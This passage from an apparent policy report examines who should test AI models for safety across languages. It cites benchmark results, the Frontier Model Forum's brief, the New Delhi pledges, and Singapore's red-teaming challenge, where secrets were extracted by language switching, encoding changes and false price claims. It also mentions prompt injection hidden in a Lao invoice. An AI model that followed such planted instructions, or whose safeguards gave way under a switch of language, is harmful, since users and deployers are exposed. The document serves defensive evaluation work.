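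In real tests, average scores have hidden large gaps between languages. Yong and colleagues reanalysed harmlessness scores that other researchers had published for four early chatbots in up to ten languages. The last column below shows each average without Arabic and Bengali, because Llama 2 had no score in either.

| Model | Published average | Lowest score | Average without Arabic and Bengali |
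|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) | 87.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) | 82.6 |
| Llama 2 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) | 77.5 |
| Vicuna | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) | 78.9 |

ChatGPT had the best average, but PaLM 2 did better in its weakest language than the other models did in theirs. The choice of languages also changes the ranking. Llama 2 is well ahead of Vicuna on the published averages, but Vicuna is slightly ahead on the eight languages they share. A developer could raise its average by leaving out the languages in which its model does worst, and might do so unintentionally if it tests only the languages it supports. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are no guide to current models, but the choice of languages can still change averages and rankings.

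Yong and colleagues recommend publishing the lowest score alongside the average. This is clearly better than publishing only the average, but the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. If a model's true rate were 95% in each of 20 languages and the developer used 100 prompts per language, the lowest score would typically be about 91%. So the developer should also publish the number of prompts and, preferably, the score for every language.

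### Knowledge tests that look like safety tests

OpenAI's IndQA, which could easily be mistaken for a local safety test, has 2,278 questions in 12 languages. These include Telugu, English and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI recruited 261 experts in India to write the questions and the criteria for a good answer. The subjects include law and ethics, religion, food and everyday life. A model checks each answer against the experts' criteria.

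IndQA is careful work, but OpenAI presents it as a test of knowledge, and a high score would not show that a model refuses dangerous requests or recognises an emergency. A buyer who sees "12 languages" and "261 experts" may assume that somebody has checked the model for harm.

IndQA is also a poor way to compare a model's performance across languages. Experts wrote different questions for each language, so a lower score in Telugu than in Hindi may only mean that the Telugu questions were harder. OpenAI kept questions that most of its strongest models had failed, which makes the test difficult and may put those models at a disadvantage in comparisons with other companies' models.

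Similarly, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card includes results on MILU, a set of exam questions in Indian languages, in its capabilities chapter, but Hindi is the only Indian language it names for the harmful-request test. Knowledge tests are easier to extend to new languages because exam questions have agreed answers that a computer can check. Deciding whether an answer about self-harm is safe requires judgment, often from someone who knows how people in that place talk about self-harm.

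IndQA shows that a large developer can find and pay experts to write test questions in Telugu. The same approach would work for safety if OpenAI asked doctors, police officers and social workers to write the dangerous questions they expect people to ask.

### Research papers often leave out the language

Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts, published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology. They discarded the 28% that were unrelated to the safety of language models and recorded which languages the rest studied.

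Of the papers that studied only English, 50.6% never named the language, while every paper on another language, or on several, named its languages. A researcher who finds that a safeguard works in English but doesn't name the language in effect presents the result as true of language models in general. A start-up that uses the paper to choose a filter for its helpline may not realise that nobody has tested the filter in Telugu.

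Papers on English alone also far outnumbered the rest, and the difference grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. Mandarin Chinese came second, with roughly a tenth as many papers. Smaller languages mostly appeared in studies of many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in a single paper that covered about 30 languages. Yong and colleagues also give Telugu and Swahili as examples. Such studies can show that a model does badly in Telugu, but they rarely have room to explain why.

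The survey leaves out machine-learning conferences and papers that discuss toxicity or bias without using the word "safety" in the abstract. Yong and colleagues chose the venues they surveyed because they expected them to be the most linguistically diverse, so the bias towards English may be stronger elsewhere. The survey also ends in 2024, too early to include many of the multilingual studies from 2025 and 2026 in the previous section.

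The submission system for these conferences already lets researchers list the languages they studied, but the organisers keep the answers private. Yong and colleagues want the answers published, which would fix part of the problem with little effort.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

A useful disclosure would let the start-up decide whether to rely on the developer's tests, repeat them or fill in what they missed. For Telugu, it might look like this, with invented figures:

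| Item | Entry for Telugu |
|---|---|
| What the developer tested | The model as rented to businesses, without standing instructions |
| Forms of the language | Telugu script, Latin letters, and Telugu mixed with English |
| Prompts | 500 translated from English and checked by native speakers; 200 native-written |
| Grading | Automated judge; two native speakers rechecked 300 answers and agreed with it on 91% |
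| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 93% on translated prompts (English: 97%); 88% on native-written prompts |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 6% (English: 2%) |
| Not tested | Medical emergencies, multi-turn conversations |

The row on forms of the language matters because a model can be safe in one form and unsafe in another. Yong and colleagues cite research in which models that stayed safe in standard Arabic script gave harmful answers when the Arabic was written in Arabizi, the Latin-letter spelling that many Arabic speakers use online. Other studies they cite got past safeguards by switching languages within a sentence. A developer that tests only formal Telugu in Telugu script could still truthfully list Telugu as tested.

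The start-up can judge how precise the results are from the number of prompts. With 500 prompts, chance could move the 93% by about two points either way, and with 200, it could move the 88% by about four and a half. The drop from English to translated Telugu is therefore probably real. The further drop on native-written prompts is less certain and may reflect harder questions rather than worse behaviour. The last row may be the most useful, since it shows which tests the start-up will have to run itself.

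Nobody can fill in a table like this for hundreds of languages at once. For the rest, Yong and colleagues urge developers to add a disclaimer for any language in which they have done no safety training, so that its speakers know about the risk. The simplest version would list every tested language and state that the developer has not tested any others for safety, which would take almost no effort. Meta has a similar rule for unlisted languages, but it hasn't necessarily tested every supported language for every kind of harm.

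Developers have one good reason to be cautious about publishing results by language. If a table showed that a model refuses 97% of weapons requests in English and 60% in Lao, an attacker would know to use Lao. But attackers can find this out themselves by trying a few dozen languages with translation software, while a small deployer or a health ministry is much less likely to run the comparison. A sensible compromise would be to publish results by language for harms such as bad medical advice, self-harm and harassment, and to share the results on weapons and malware privately with an AI safety institute until the developer has fixed the weakness. The developer of an open-weight model would need to fix any weakness on weapons requests before release.

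## What is the case for making the developer responsible?

The case for making the developer responsible is strongest for dangerous requests that anyone can translate, because only the developer can stop a hosted model from answering them in every product at once. The case is weaker for local harms that a company on another continent may never have heard of. Fairness is another reason, since developers earn money in the countries where people use their models.

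### One repair can reach many products

A developer can change how a model behaves in a language by changing what it trains on. In 2025 Anthropic began collecting better training text in ten Indian languages, including Telugu, and by February 2026 it reported that its models had improved. That work was mostly about fluency, but a developer could add Telugu examples of refusals and medical emergencies in much the same way. A start-up that rents the model usually has to rely on filters and instructions.

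Having the developer fix a fault once can save a lot of work. Suppose 30 Telugu services use the same model, and each start-up would need 20 working days to find a fault and build a filter against it. Together they would need 600 days and produce 30 different filters, some of them bad. If the developer can fix the model in 150 days, it saves most of that work and also protects people whose service would never have tested anything. But if there are only three Telugu services, the start-ups need 60 days in total, which is less than the developer's 150. Judged only by the work saved, the argument is therefore weakest for small languages, which have the fewest products.

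A developer also can't assume that a fix in one language, such as Hindi, will carry over to another, such as Lao. In the study by Shah and colleagues, the extra training behind Sarvam-M apparently helped only in the Indian languages it targeted.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) says it is unclear whether safety gets worse outside English because of the model, the filters around it, or both. The Forum therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. If the model refuses a request in English but answers it in Telugu with all filters off, the model itself is at fault and the developer can retrain it. If the model behaves well alone but the product fails, the filters need checking, and they could belong to either the developer or the company deploying the model.

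Others besides the developer can retrain an open-weight model, and the developer may not know where people use it. Before release, though, the developer can still find out which languages the model understands, and it can check whether the model will explain in Lao how to make a nerve agent without knowing who the users will be. Deciding whether to test the model on maternal health in Telugu does require some idea of who will use it and for what, which the deployer is more likely to have.

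Switching languages to get around refusals matters less when a model's weights are open, because a skilled attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away and then ask in English. Weak refusals in Telugu are still a problem for Telugu speakers and for anyone who uses the model through a service that keeps its original safeguards. A corrected version helps only the deployers who install it, so the developer of an open-weight model has to do most of its testing before release.

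### The developer earns from the market

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens Bengaluru Office, Unveils Major Indian Partnerships Across Sectors*. DESIblitz reports that the company's run-rate revenue there (recent sales projected over a full year) doubled in the months after October 2025. It seems fair that a company selling in a country should pay to make its product safe for people there.

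Revenue is a poor guide to which languages need testing, though. The growth in India came from large enterprises, digital firms and start-ups, and many of them probably use Claude in English. A Telugu helpline brings in very little by comparison, and a language with 50,000 speakers might bring in almost nothing. Some developers release their model weights for free and earn nothing directly from any language. Revenue shows that large developers can afford to test, but it would be a mistake to set each language's testing budget by what its speakers pay.

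Developers are more likely to withdraw from small languages if they weigh testing costs against revenue one language at a time. Suppose a full safety test costs $100,000 a year in each language, and a developer's 100 smallest languages earn it $20,000 each. If the developer judges each language separately, all 100 lose money and it has a reason to block them. If a regulator instead treats testing as a single cost of selling the model at all, the bill for those languages is $10 million, which a large developer could pay out of its sales in bigger languages.

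Even then the developer could save the $10 million by blocking the 100 languages, so a burdensome duty could still leave their speakers unable to use the model in their own language. Removing a language from the official list would do the developer little harm, but blocking it would drive away users and sometimes block people who mix languages. The risk of withdrawal is a good reason to keep the minimum test for a small language cheap, but a weaker reason to have no minimum, because speakers would then go on using a model that nobody had checked in their language.

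### A weakness in one language is open to everyone

When an attacker exploits a weakly protected language, the harm may fall on people who have never heard of the language or the deployer. Besides simple translation, attackers can mix languages in one message, write a language in an unusual script, or hide instructions in a document that an AI system will read, according to the Frontier Model Forum. An accountant in Ohio who uses only English could be harmed by an invoice containing hidden instructions in Lao if the assistant that opens it follows them.

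The best argument for making the developer responsible is that it is the only company with a stake in all the products a safety failure affects. A start-up working in Telugu has little reason to pay to protect other companies' products.

A developer can't test a model in depth in all of the world's 7,000 or so languages, but it doesn't have to, because a model gives little help in a language it barely understands. The developer could start by translating 40 harmless questions and 40 dangerous requests into every language that translation software covers. If the model can't follow the harmless questions, in-depth testing in that language can be left until the next model. If it follows them and also helps with the dangerous requests, the developer should bring in native speakers at once. A model that understands a language but writes it badly should still count as understanding it, since an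 attacker can ask for the answer in English.

A screen of 40 dangerous requests per language would only separate the languages that need attention from those that can wait. Even if a model refused all 40, its true failure rate could be as high as about 7%, and bad translations could make a language look safer than it is. So the developer should not publish the result as a safety score, and should repeat the screen with each new model.

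### The industry's proposal for three tiers

In a July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum also proposes giving some languages more attention than others. The Forum is an industry body with Anthropic as a founding member, so the brief is a fair indication of what large developers consider feasible. The brief covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

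The Forum suggests three tiers of coverage. High-priority languages would get the fullest coverage, and the Forum would choose them by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, available resources, and variety of scripts and language families. A second group would get basic coverage. Low-resource languages would get a minimum "safety floor" and some targeted research. Telugu could fall into either of the first two tiers, since the Forum doesn't assign languages to them. The Forum doesn't define the safety floor either, so a developer could claim that almost anything meets it.

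The Forum wants jailbreak testing to cover more languages than ordinary use would justify, because an attacker can exploit a language that few customers speak. This is sensible, and it implies that market size is the wrong basis for choosing which languages to test for jailbreaks.

The brief is more demanding about method. Testers should measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do by searching the web in the same language. For an attacker with translation software, a fairer comparison would also include everything available in English. The Forum also recommends testing combinations of language, cultural setting and fluency. Ten languages, two settings and two levels of fluency make 40 combinations, not counting dialects.

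Even weapons tests may need some local knowledge. The Forum gives the example of a country with few legal controls on biological materials, where an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help. Testers using a translated test could misjudge how much harm such an answer would do.

The Forum wants results reported by language, type of harm and method of attack, and by dialect or script where relevant, along with how often the graders disagreed. It advises against relying on a single overall score. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, published two months later, gives only an overall rate, though much of that test covers subjects outside the brief.

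The Forum calls this work a shared priority for developers, deployers and governments. It describes national AI safety institutes as "natural partners" because they can bring together local experts and provide secure facilities. Developers need this help because few people are both fluent in a given language and expert in a subject such as nerve agents. Export-control law may also limit which foreign experts can see the test questions, and each additional translator or translation service increases the risk that dangerous material will leak.

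But the proposal would move some of the cost from companies to taxpayers, including taxpayers in countries that earn little from AI. The Forum doesn't propose how to divide the cost. A developer could reasonably ask an institute for expertise and pay for it.

### When a model answers in an unsupported language

If the helpline gives a woman dangerous advice, the developer may say that it never supported Telugu. This defence has some merit, because models pick up languages from stray training text and no company can promise good results in all of them. A start-up that reads the list of supported languages and uses Telugu anyway has made its own decision, and it is responsible for that decision under Meta's terms for Llama.

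The woman using the helpline has never seen the list, so if she gets a fluent answer in Telugu, she will assume that the service works in Telugu. An attacker can ignore a label saying that a language is out of scope, and may even use it to decide where to try.

The defence is particularly weak for a developer that hosts its own model. Software can usually identify the language of a message, so the developer could add a warning or decline to answer. If it does neither and charges for the answer, it is supporting the language in practice. If it charges by the token, the customer may pay more, because unsupported languages often need more tokens for the same text.

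Anthropic could hardly use this defence anyway, because it tells people that they can chat with Claude in any language. A developer that wants to limit its responsibility should tell users about the limit. For an ordinary question, it could put a short warning in the user's language above the answer. For a possible emergency, it could tell the person to contact a doctor or call a local emergency number. Blocking the language completely would be safer for the developer, but users would lose answers that might have helped them.

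Requiring safety tests only in the languages a developer lists as supported would encourage developers to shorten their lists, because they could then avoid the duty without changing the model. It would be better to base the duty on which languages the model understands, with lighter requirements for languages that few people use. The list should count for more with open-weight models, because the developer can't intervene after release, but deployers still need to know what the developer did and didn't test in each language. National law may define the duty differently.

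### What developers promised in New Delhi

Developers have publicly accepted a small part of the duty. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. These are two voluntary pledges, to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to strengthen evaluations across languages and local contexts.

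In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw says the language pledge is meant "to ensure that AI works effectively across languages and across countries", with special emphasis on the Global South. The ministry's description, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, also refers to the "effectiveness" of AI systems.

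Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls the pledges "a pair of safety commitments", which overstates what they require. Under the minister's wording, a company could meet the language pledge with a knowledge test such as IndQA, without testing whether its model refuses harmful requests.

Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* describes the practical work as working with governments and local groups to build datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages. This would be useful, but a company can help build a benchmark without running it on its own model and publishing the score. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, reports that companies may share the usage statistics either directly or through international collaborations.

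*The Big Picture* (The Asia Group, 2026) lists 11 participants in the pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, BharatGen, Cohere, Gnani AI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sarvam AI and Soket. These include Indian developers as well as large foreign ones, so the pledge isn't only a demand on American companies. *The Big Picture* gives the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, as the deadline for the usage statistics but mentions none for the language evaluations.

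The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary system in which companies describe how they manage AI risks. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) reviewed the framework's first round for the Brookings Institution and found that its flexibility encouraged a wide range of organisations to take part but made their reports hard to compare. If one company reports scores in 20 languages and another describes its commitment to diversity, a buyer can't tell which model is safer in Telugu. In a March 2026 update to its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), the OECD promised a streamlined version.

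At least one signatory, Anthropic, has reported on the language pledge. In July 2026, it updated its web page on voluntary commitments and linked the New Delhi pledges to a short account of its multilingual work. Anthropic says its evaluations increasingly use native-written prompts and native-speaker judgment, and that it works with "emerging AI safety institutes" and local researchers on under-represented languages. The approach sounds right, but Anthropic doesn't name any languages or give any results in the account. It placed the account under the heading "Democratizing Model Access" and linked its sections on risk assessment to other agreements.

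Anthropic is also working in India with the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, an Indian organisation, to develop tests on subjects such as farming and law. DESIblitz reports that Anthropic plans to release the tests publicly. Other people could then check the results, which would be more useful than another general statement. But these tests measure how well Claude performs local tasks, so someone would still need to write questions that test how it handles dangerous requests.

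The record of earlier pledges is a reason for caution. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* compares the New Delhi commitments with those made at the 2024 Seoul summit, where companies promised to set limits on severe risks and not to release models that exceeded them. Several of those companies had still not published the promised safety frameworks. The New Delhi pledges require less, so companies may find them easier to keep, but outsiders would have trouble showing that a company had broken one.

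### Who checks the developer's results

A company that tests its own model has a conflict of interest. It can choose the languages, write the prompts, pick the judge and decide which results to publish. The results can look too good even if the company doesn't cheat. If a test in Lao gives a bad score, the company may honestly decide the translation was poor and leave Lao out, while nobody rechecks a good score in French.

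Civil-society groups raised this problem two months after the summit. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the language pledge as a major step but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent evaluations by people outside the companies, and suggest that researchers, human-rights groups, regulators and AI safety institutes create a system for this. Some companies already give outside researchers access, but Bhatia and colleagues object that this lets a company choose its own evaluators. They also want companies to stop threatening good-faith researchers with legal action.

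They accept that companies will continue to run internal tests, and ask the companies to publish detailed results regularly and tell the communities they consulted what has improved since. In Telugu, for example, a developer might report that its model missed 12 of 90 emergencies in March and 5 of the same 90 in September. Readers would need to know whether the developer had trained on those 90 cases in the meantime, because if it had, the improvement might not extend to new ones.

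Bhatia and colleagues are advocates, and they offer no direct evidence that independent tests find more faults, but they make a good case that outsiders ask better questions. A health test translated from English may contain little about tuberculosis, which is common in India. For a test suite called Samiksha, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Indian community health workers, who knew which words people use and how long an answer they want. A developer can pay for this kind of knowledge, as Microsoft's involvement shows, but a local tester who depends on the developer for the next contract may hesitate to publish a bad result.

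Independent testers don't always publish their full results either. The government institutes that ran the ten-language joint exercise didn't reveal which model was which, so a start-up couldn't use the results to choose between the two. Contracts for outside testing therefore need to settle the right to publish before anyone sees the scores.

For weapons tests, a safety institute could publish only whether the developer had fixed the faults the institute found. For other harms, developers could pay for the tests and let outside experts choose the questions, grade the answers and publish the results.

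## What is the case for making the deployer responsible?

The deployer should test the finished product, because it chooses the purpose, the users and the languages, and because nobody else can see everything it has added to the model. It can also delay a launch or leave out a language that isn't ready. These are good reasons for making it test its own instructions, filters and documents, but weaker reasons for making it test the underlying model, which most deployers can't repair.

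### The purpose determines what counts as a fault

The technology arm of KBank, a large Thai bank, built a chatbot to explain insurance cover and other benefits to staff. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that testers tried it in Thai, Thai in Latin letters, English, and a mixture of Thai and English. When they asked in Thai about shares on the Thai stock exchange, the chatbot named specific securities in a way that someone could take as investment advice. A developer testing the model alone might have marked that answer as helpful, but it was a fault because the bank had never approved the chatbot to recommend shares. GovInsider doesn't report whether the same thing happened in English, so the case supports testing products but doesn't show that Thai was the problem.

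The same model can also be fairly safe in one kind of product and unsafe in another. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in English, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, an English-based creole common in Singapore. In one task from the paper's SGToxicGuard dataset, the model replies to a hateful remark in a conversation. In another, it rewrites a hateful statement as an engaging tweet. The table gives the share of hateful outputs.

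| Model | Conversation, English | Conversation, Tamil | Tweet, English | Tweet, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 36.2% |
| SEA-LION v2 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 10.2% | 33.8% |
| SeaLLM v3 | 2.9% | 14.6% | 9.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 4.0% | 33.2% | 57.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.2% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 60.1% |

A company that tested GPT-4o mini only in Tamil conversation would have found almost nothing wrong, and could then have used it to build a tool for writing social-media posts. In a third task, the model had to complete a hateful sentence with either a social group or a neutral option. GPT-4o mini chose a group 3% of the time in English and 73% in Tamil. The models tested are older, and GPT-4o mini graded the conversations and tweets, including its own. The weakness in Tamil is in the models themselves, so their developers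 could also have found it.

Other faults come from what the deployer adds. Khushi Baby, an Indian non-profit, runs ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers. According to Microsoft, whose researchers developed the underlying technology, ASHABot connects a general model to India's public health manuals and accepts voice notes. If a manual is out of date, or the software mistranscribes a word for bleeding, the answer can be wrong even if the developer tested the model thoroughly.

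The deployer's power to hold a product back is also useful, but limited. The start-up with the Telugu helpline could open it in English and Hindi first, and add Telugu once that version passes its emergency tests. Some women would write in Telugu anyway, so the helpline would need to recognise the language and pass them to a nurse.

### Singapore's 2026 red teaming challenge

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 80 experts from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to attack seven simulated applications. The challenge tested for data leakage, where an application reveals information that it should protect, whereas IMDA's first challenge, in 2024, tested models for stereotypes. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) explains that the organisers hid a secret string in each application, and participants scored points by extracting it. They had three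 hours, divided equally between English and their regional language. The 12 regional languages included Hindi, Khmer and Malay. The applications ran on Google's Gemma 3 27B or on a version that AI Singapore had adapted for Southeast Asia.

Several of the weaknesses were in the software around the model, so Google could not have found them by testing Gemma. A coding assistant ran its programs in a compartment that could control the whole computer. A research assistant would fetch pages from a private internal network. A vending machine would sell a drink the user couldn't afford once the user convinced the model that the price had changed, because nothing outside the model checked the price.

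IMDA sorted the attacks into four types and calculated how often attempts succeeded:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing that hides the intent of the request | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Changes to spelling, encoding or format | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appeals to authority, politeness or local custom | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Secret requested as part of a technical task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

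GovInsider's report that the applications were "far more secure" in English is true of only one type of attack. In regional languages, they were somewhat less secure against another type, about as secure against a third, and more secure against appeals to authority or custom. The rates also depend on the participants' skill and which attacks they chose, so they don't predict how often a real product would leak.

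The most quoted result comes from an earlier summary, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). A participant needed 58 attempts over 1.09 hours to get the secret out of one application in English, while in Khmer the first attempt worked instantly. This was one person attacking one application, which had no real safeguards and was apparently the easiest of the seven. The two documents also differ on whether the participant asked the same question in both languages. In another Khmer example, an application did not reveal its secret when asked a question, then revealed it in answer to the identical question after the organisers had changed only the secret. Some of the difference between 58 attempts and one could therefore be luck.

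The Vietnamese team reported that it solved its easy challenges within 30 minutes but had less success when it tried Vietnamese prompts on applications in other regional languages, such as Malay. The Singaporean team found that colloquial Malay worked better than formal Malay translated from English. A deployer therefore can't assume that testing in a neighbouring language covers its own, or that testing with formal translations will reveal the worst faults.

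IMDA addresses its recommendations to both developers and deployers. A start-up that rents a model could follow most of them:

- Ask the same question many times, with small changes in wording, both before launch and after each update. A single refusal proves little.
- Judge what a user wants from the whole conversation, including slang and indirect requests.
- Check answers before the user sees them, and look for paraphrased or partial leaks as well as exact matches.
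- Put a separate check between the model and any action it can take, such as a payment.
- Involve native speakers in designing the safeguards, and attack each supported language in everyday speech and in mixtures with English.

IMDA also recommends fine-tuning an application separately for each language, which is harder for a small company and has its own risks. An easier precaution is to limit what the application can reveal. The helpline doesn't need access to every woman's full medical record to recognise a danger sign.

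### A safety filter may not work in the product's language

A small deployer will often buy or download a safety filter instead of building one, so it needs to know whether the filter works in its language. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 filters on RabakBench, a set of 5,364 messages in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, of which 76.6% were harmful. The researchers collected 1,341 Singlish messages from local forums and automated attacks, and rewrote some of the forum comments as requests to a chatbot. Three language models labelled the messages by majority vote, and another translated them into the other three languages, with people checking samples at several stages.

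The team scored each filter with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, with recall *R*, the share of harmful messages that the filter flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A perfect filter scores 100%. These are some of the results:

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
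| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

Amazon's filter scored 0.6 in Tamil, which means it caught about three of roughly 1,000 harmful messages. A deployer that tested it only in Singlish would have had no warning of this. Similarly, WildGuard is among the best filters in Singlish but almost useless in Tamil.

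The high scores are less reassuring than they look because most of the messages are harmful. A filter that blocked everything would score about 87%, more than the average of any filter in the test. The start-up should also check how often a filter blocks harmless messages. Chua and colleagues found that most filters treated a common Singlish expression of frustration, which mentions jumping onto a train track, as a serious risk of self-harm. On a helpline, that mistake could take a nurse away from a real emergency.

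The ranking is also somewhat unfair. About a fifth of the Singlish messages came from automated attacks on five filters, and four of those filters, including Amazon's, are among the 13. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) adds that forum text mostly reflects how people talk to each other, not to a chatbot. Neither problem is likely to explain a score near zero. Since two free filters did well in all four languages, a deployer could avoid the worst failures by comparing a few filters before choosing one.

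### What local organisations can add

The Samiksha test suite shows what a deployer can learn from people who work with its users. For the first version, described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. They didn't interview community health workers directly, but the organisations reported that these workers prefer short answers, while patients want longer, more reassuring ones. Fifteen paid native speakers then wrote 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One example they worked from described a woman who can't speak freely to her gynaecologist because the doctor tells her mother everything.

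*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, later expanded the work to 11 languages, including Telugu, and to law, education and finance. The researchers consulted 14 organisations, collected more than 23,000 questions and tested 17 models. Health had the lowest average human rating, 2.58 out of 3, although education and finance were only slightly higher at 2.65.

A deployer could easily fix some of the faults. Models sometimes answered Indian users' Bengali questions with payment services or labour law from Bangladesh, where Bengali is the main language. The researchers hadn't told the models where the users were. A deployer in Kolkata could add the users' location to its standing instructions in one sentence, whereas a developer can't build that location into the model without giving Bangladeshi users wrong answers.

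Like IndQA, though, Samiksha isn't a safety test. Its reviewers rated whether answers were clear, complete, trustworthy and locally relevant. Hamna and colleagues also found that questions people wrote from scratch tended to be less urgent than those real users ask.

Deployers can fill that gap from their own records if users consent. The team had 260 real questions from a chatbot's logs but left them out of the evaluation, partly because many made little sense outside the conversation. In one, a user asked how to take the "shadow pill", probably Chhaya, a contraceptive whose name means "shadow". An Indian health organisation with the whole conversation could probably work that out, but a foreign developer might discard the question as a bad translation.

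The method can work elsewhere too. *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, by CIP, one of the partners, mentions a smaller version in Sri Lanka that found major gaps in how models perform there.

### Small deployers have little money or power

The health organisations in the Samiksha pilot were willing to help, but most could spare only a few hours, and nobody paid them. Writing test questions and scoring answers in detail would have been too much work for them. Since four of the five already ran chatbots, a law requiring deployers to test would apply to organisations like these.

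Paying native speakers isn't necessarily the main expense. The pilot paid 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation, so writing all 810 questions cost 8,100 rupees, less than $100. Scoring one model's answers once would cost another 16,200 rupees. These figures exclude recruitment, training, coordination and checking. The paid reviewers also found it hard to judge whether medical answers were accurate, so a helpline needs clinicians as well. Automated judges are a poor substitute for native speakers, because the two sets of scores had a correlation of only about 0.13, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

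A small deployer also has limited power to fix the problems it finds. If the model overlooks a Telugu phrase for bleeding, the start-up can add the phrase to its list of danger signs. If the model sometimes encourages self-harm in Telugu, the start-up can add a filter, change models or close the service, but it can't retrain a model that it rents. It could report the fault, but a developer with millions of customers may be slow to fix it. The developer might also mistake the tests for an attack, because they can involve sending hundreds of dangerous requests from one account. Developers should permit these tests and give deployers a way to report the results.

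These limits are a good reason to keep the deployer's duty narrow, but they don't remove it. A company that can't afford to check whether its helpline recognises an emergency in Telugu shouldn't offer the helpline in Telugu. But it would be unreasonable to expect the same company to test whether the model will help someone make nerve agents in Lao.

Updates are a harder problem, because a developer can change a hosted model after the deployer has tested it. The start-up can rerun its tests, as IMDA recommends, but a small test may miss a serious change. Suppose the test has 200 Telugu questions and failures rise from 8 to 16 after an update. The failure rate has doubled, but chance could still explain the difference. With 1,000 questions, chance would be an unlikely explanation for a rise from 40 to 80.

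The developer should therefore warn deployers before an update and keep the old version running long enough for them to retest. Open-weight models make retesting easier because a downloaded copy stays the same until the deployer replaces it.

### When fine-tuning makes a deployer a developer

A deployer that fine-tunes a model, even on harmless examples, can no longer rely on the developer's safety tests, because the developer tested a different model. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 ordinary questions and answers unrelated to safety and translated them from English into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time, then sent the models 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of the fine-tuning. The table shows how often some of the models complied before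 and after a single pass through the examples.

| Model | Fine-tuning language | Harmful requests in English | Harmful requests in the fine-tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

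Llama became safer in Hindi and less safe in English. Qwen looked much safer in both languages, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so the training may simply have damaged it.

A larger model, Gemma 3 4B, had the opposite problem to Llama. It generally complied with fewer harmful English requests after fine-tuning in another language, but the version fine-tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. A start-up that retested only in English could have concluded that its model was safer. It couldn't rely on a knowledge test either, because changes in safety didn't consistently follow changes in ability.

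All six models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may keep their safeguards better. The main settings were also fairly aggressive, although the Gemma 1B model became less safe with gentler ones too. Other work suggests that the risk isn't limited to these languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on harmless data in new, and even artificial, languages weakened a model's safeguards.

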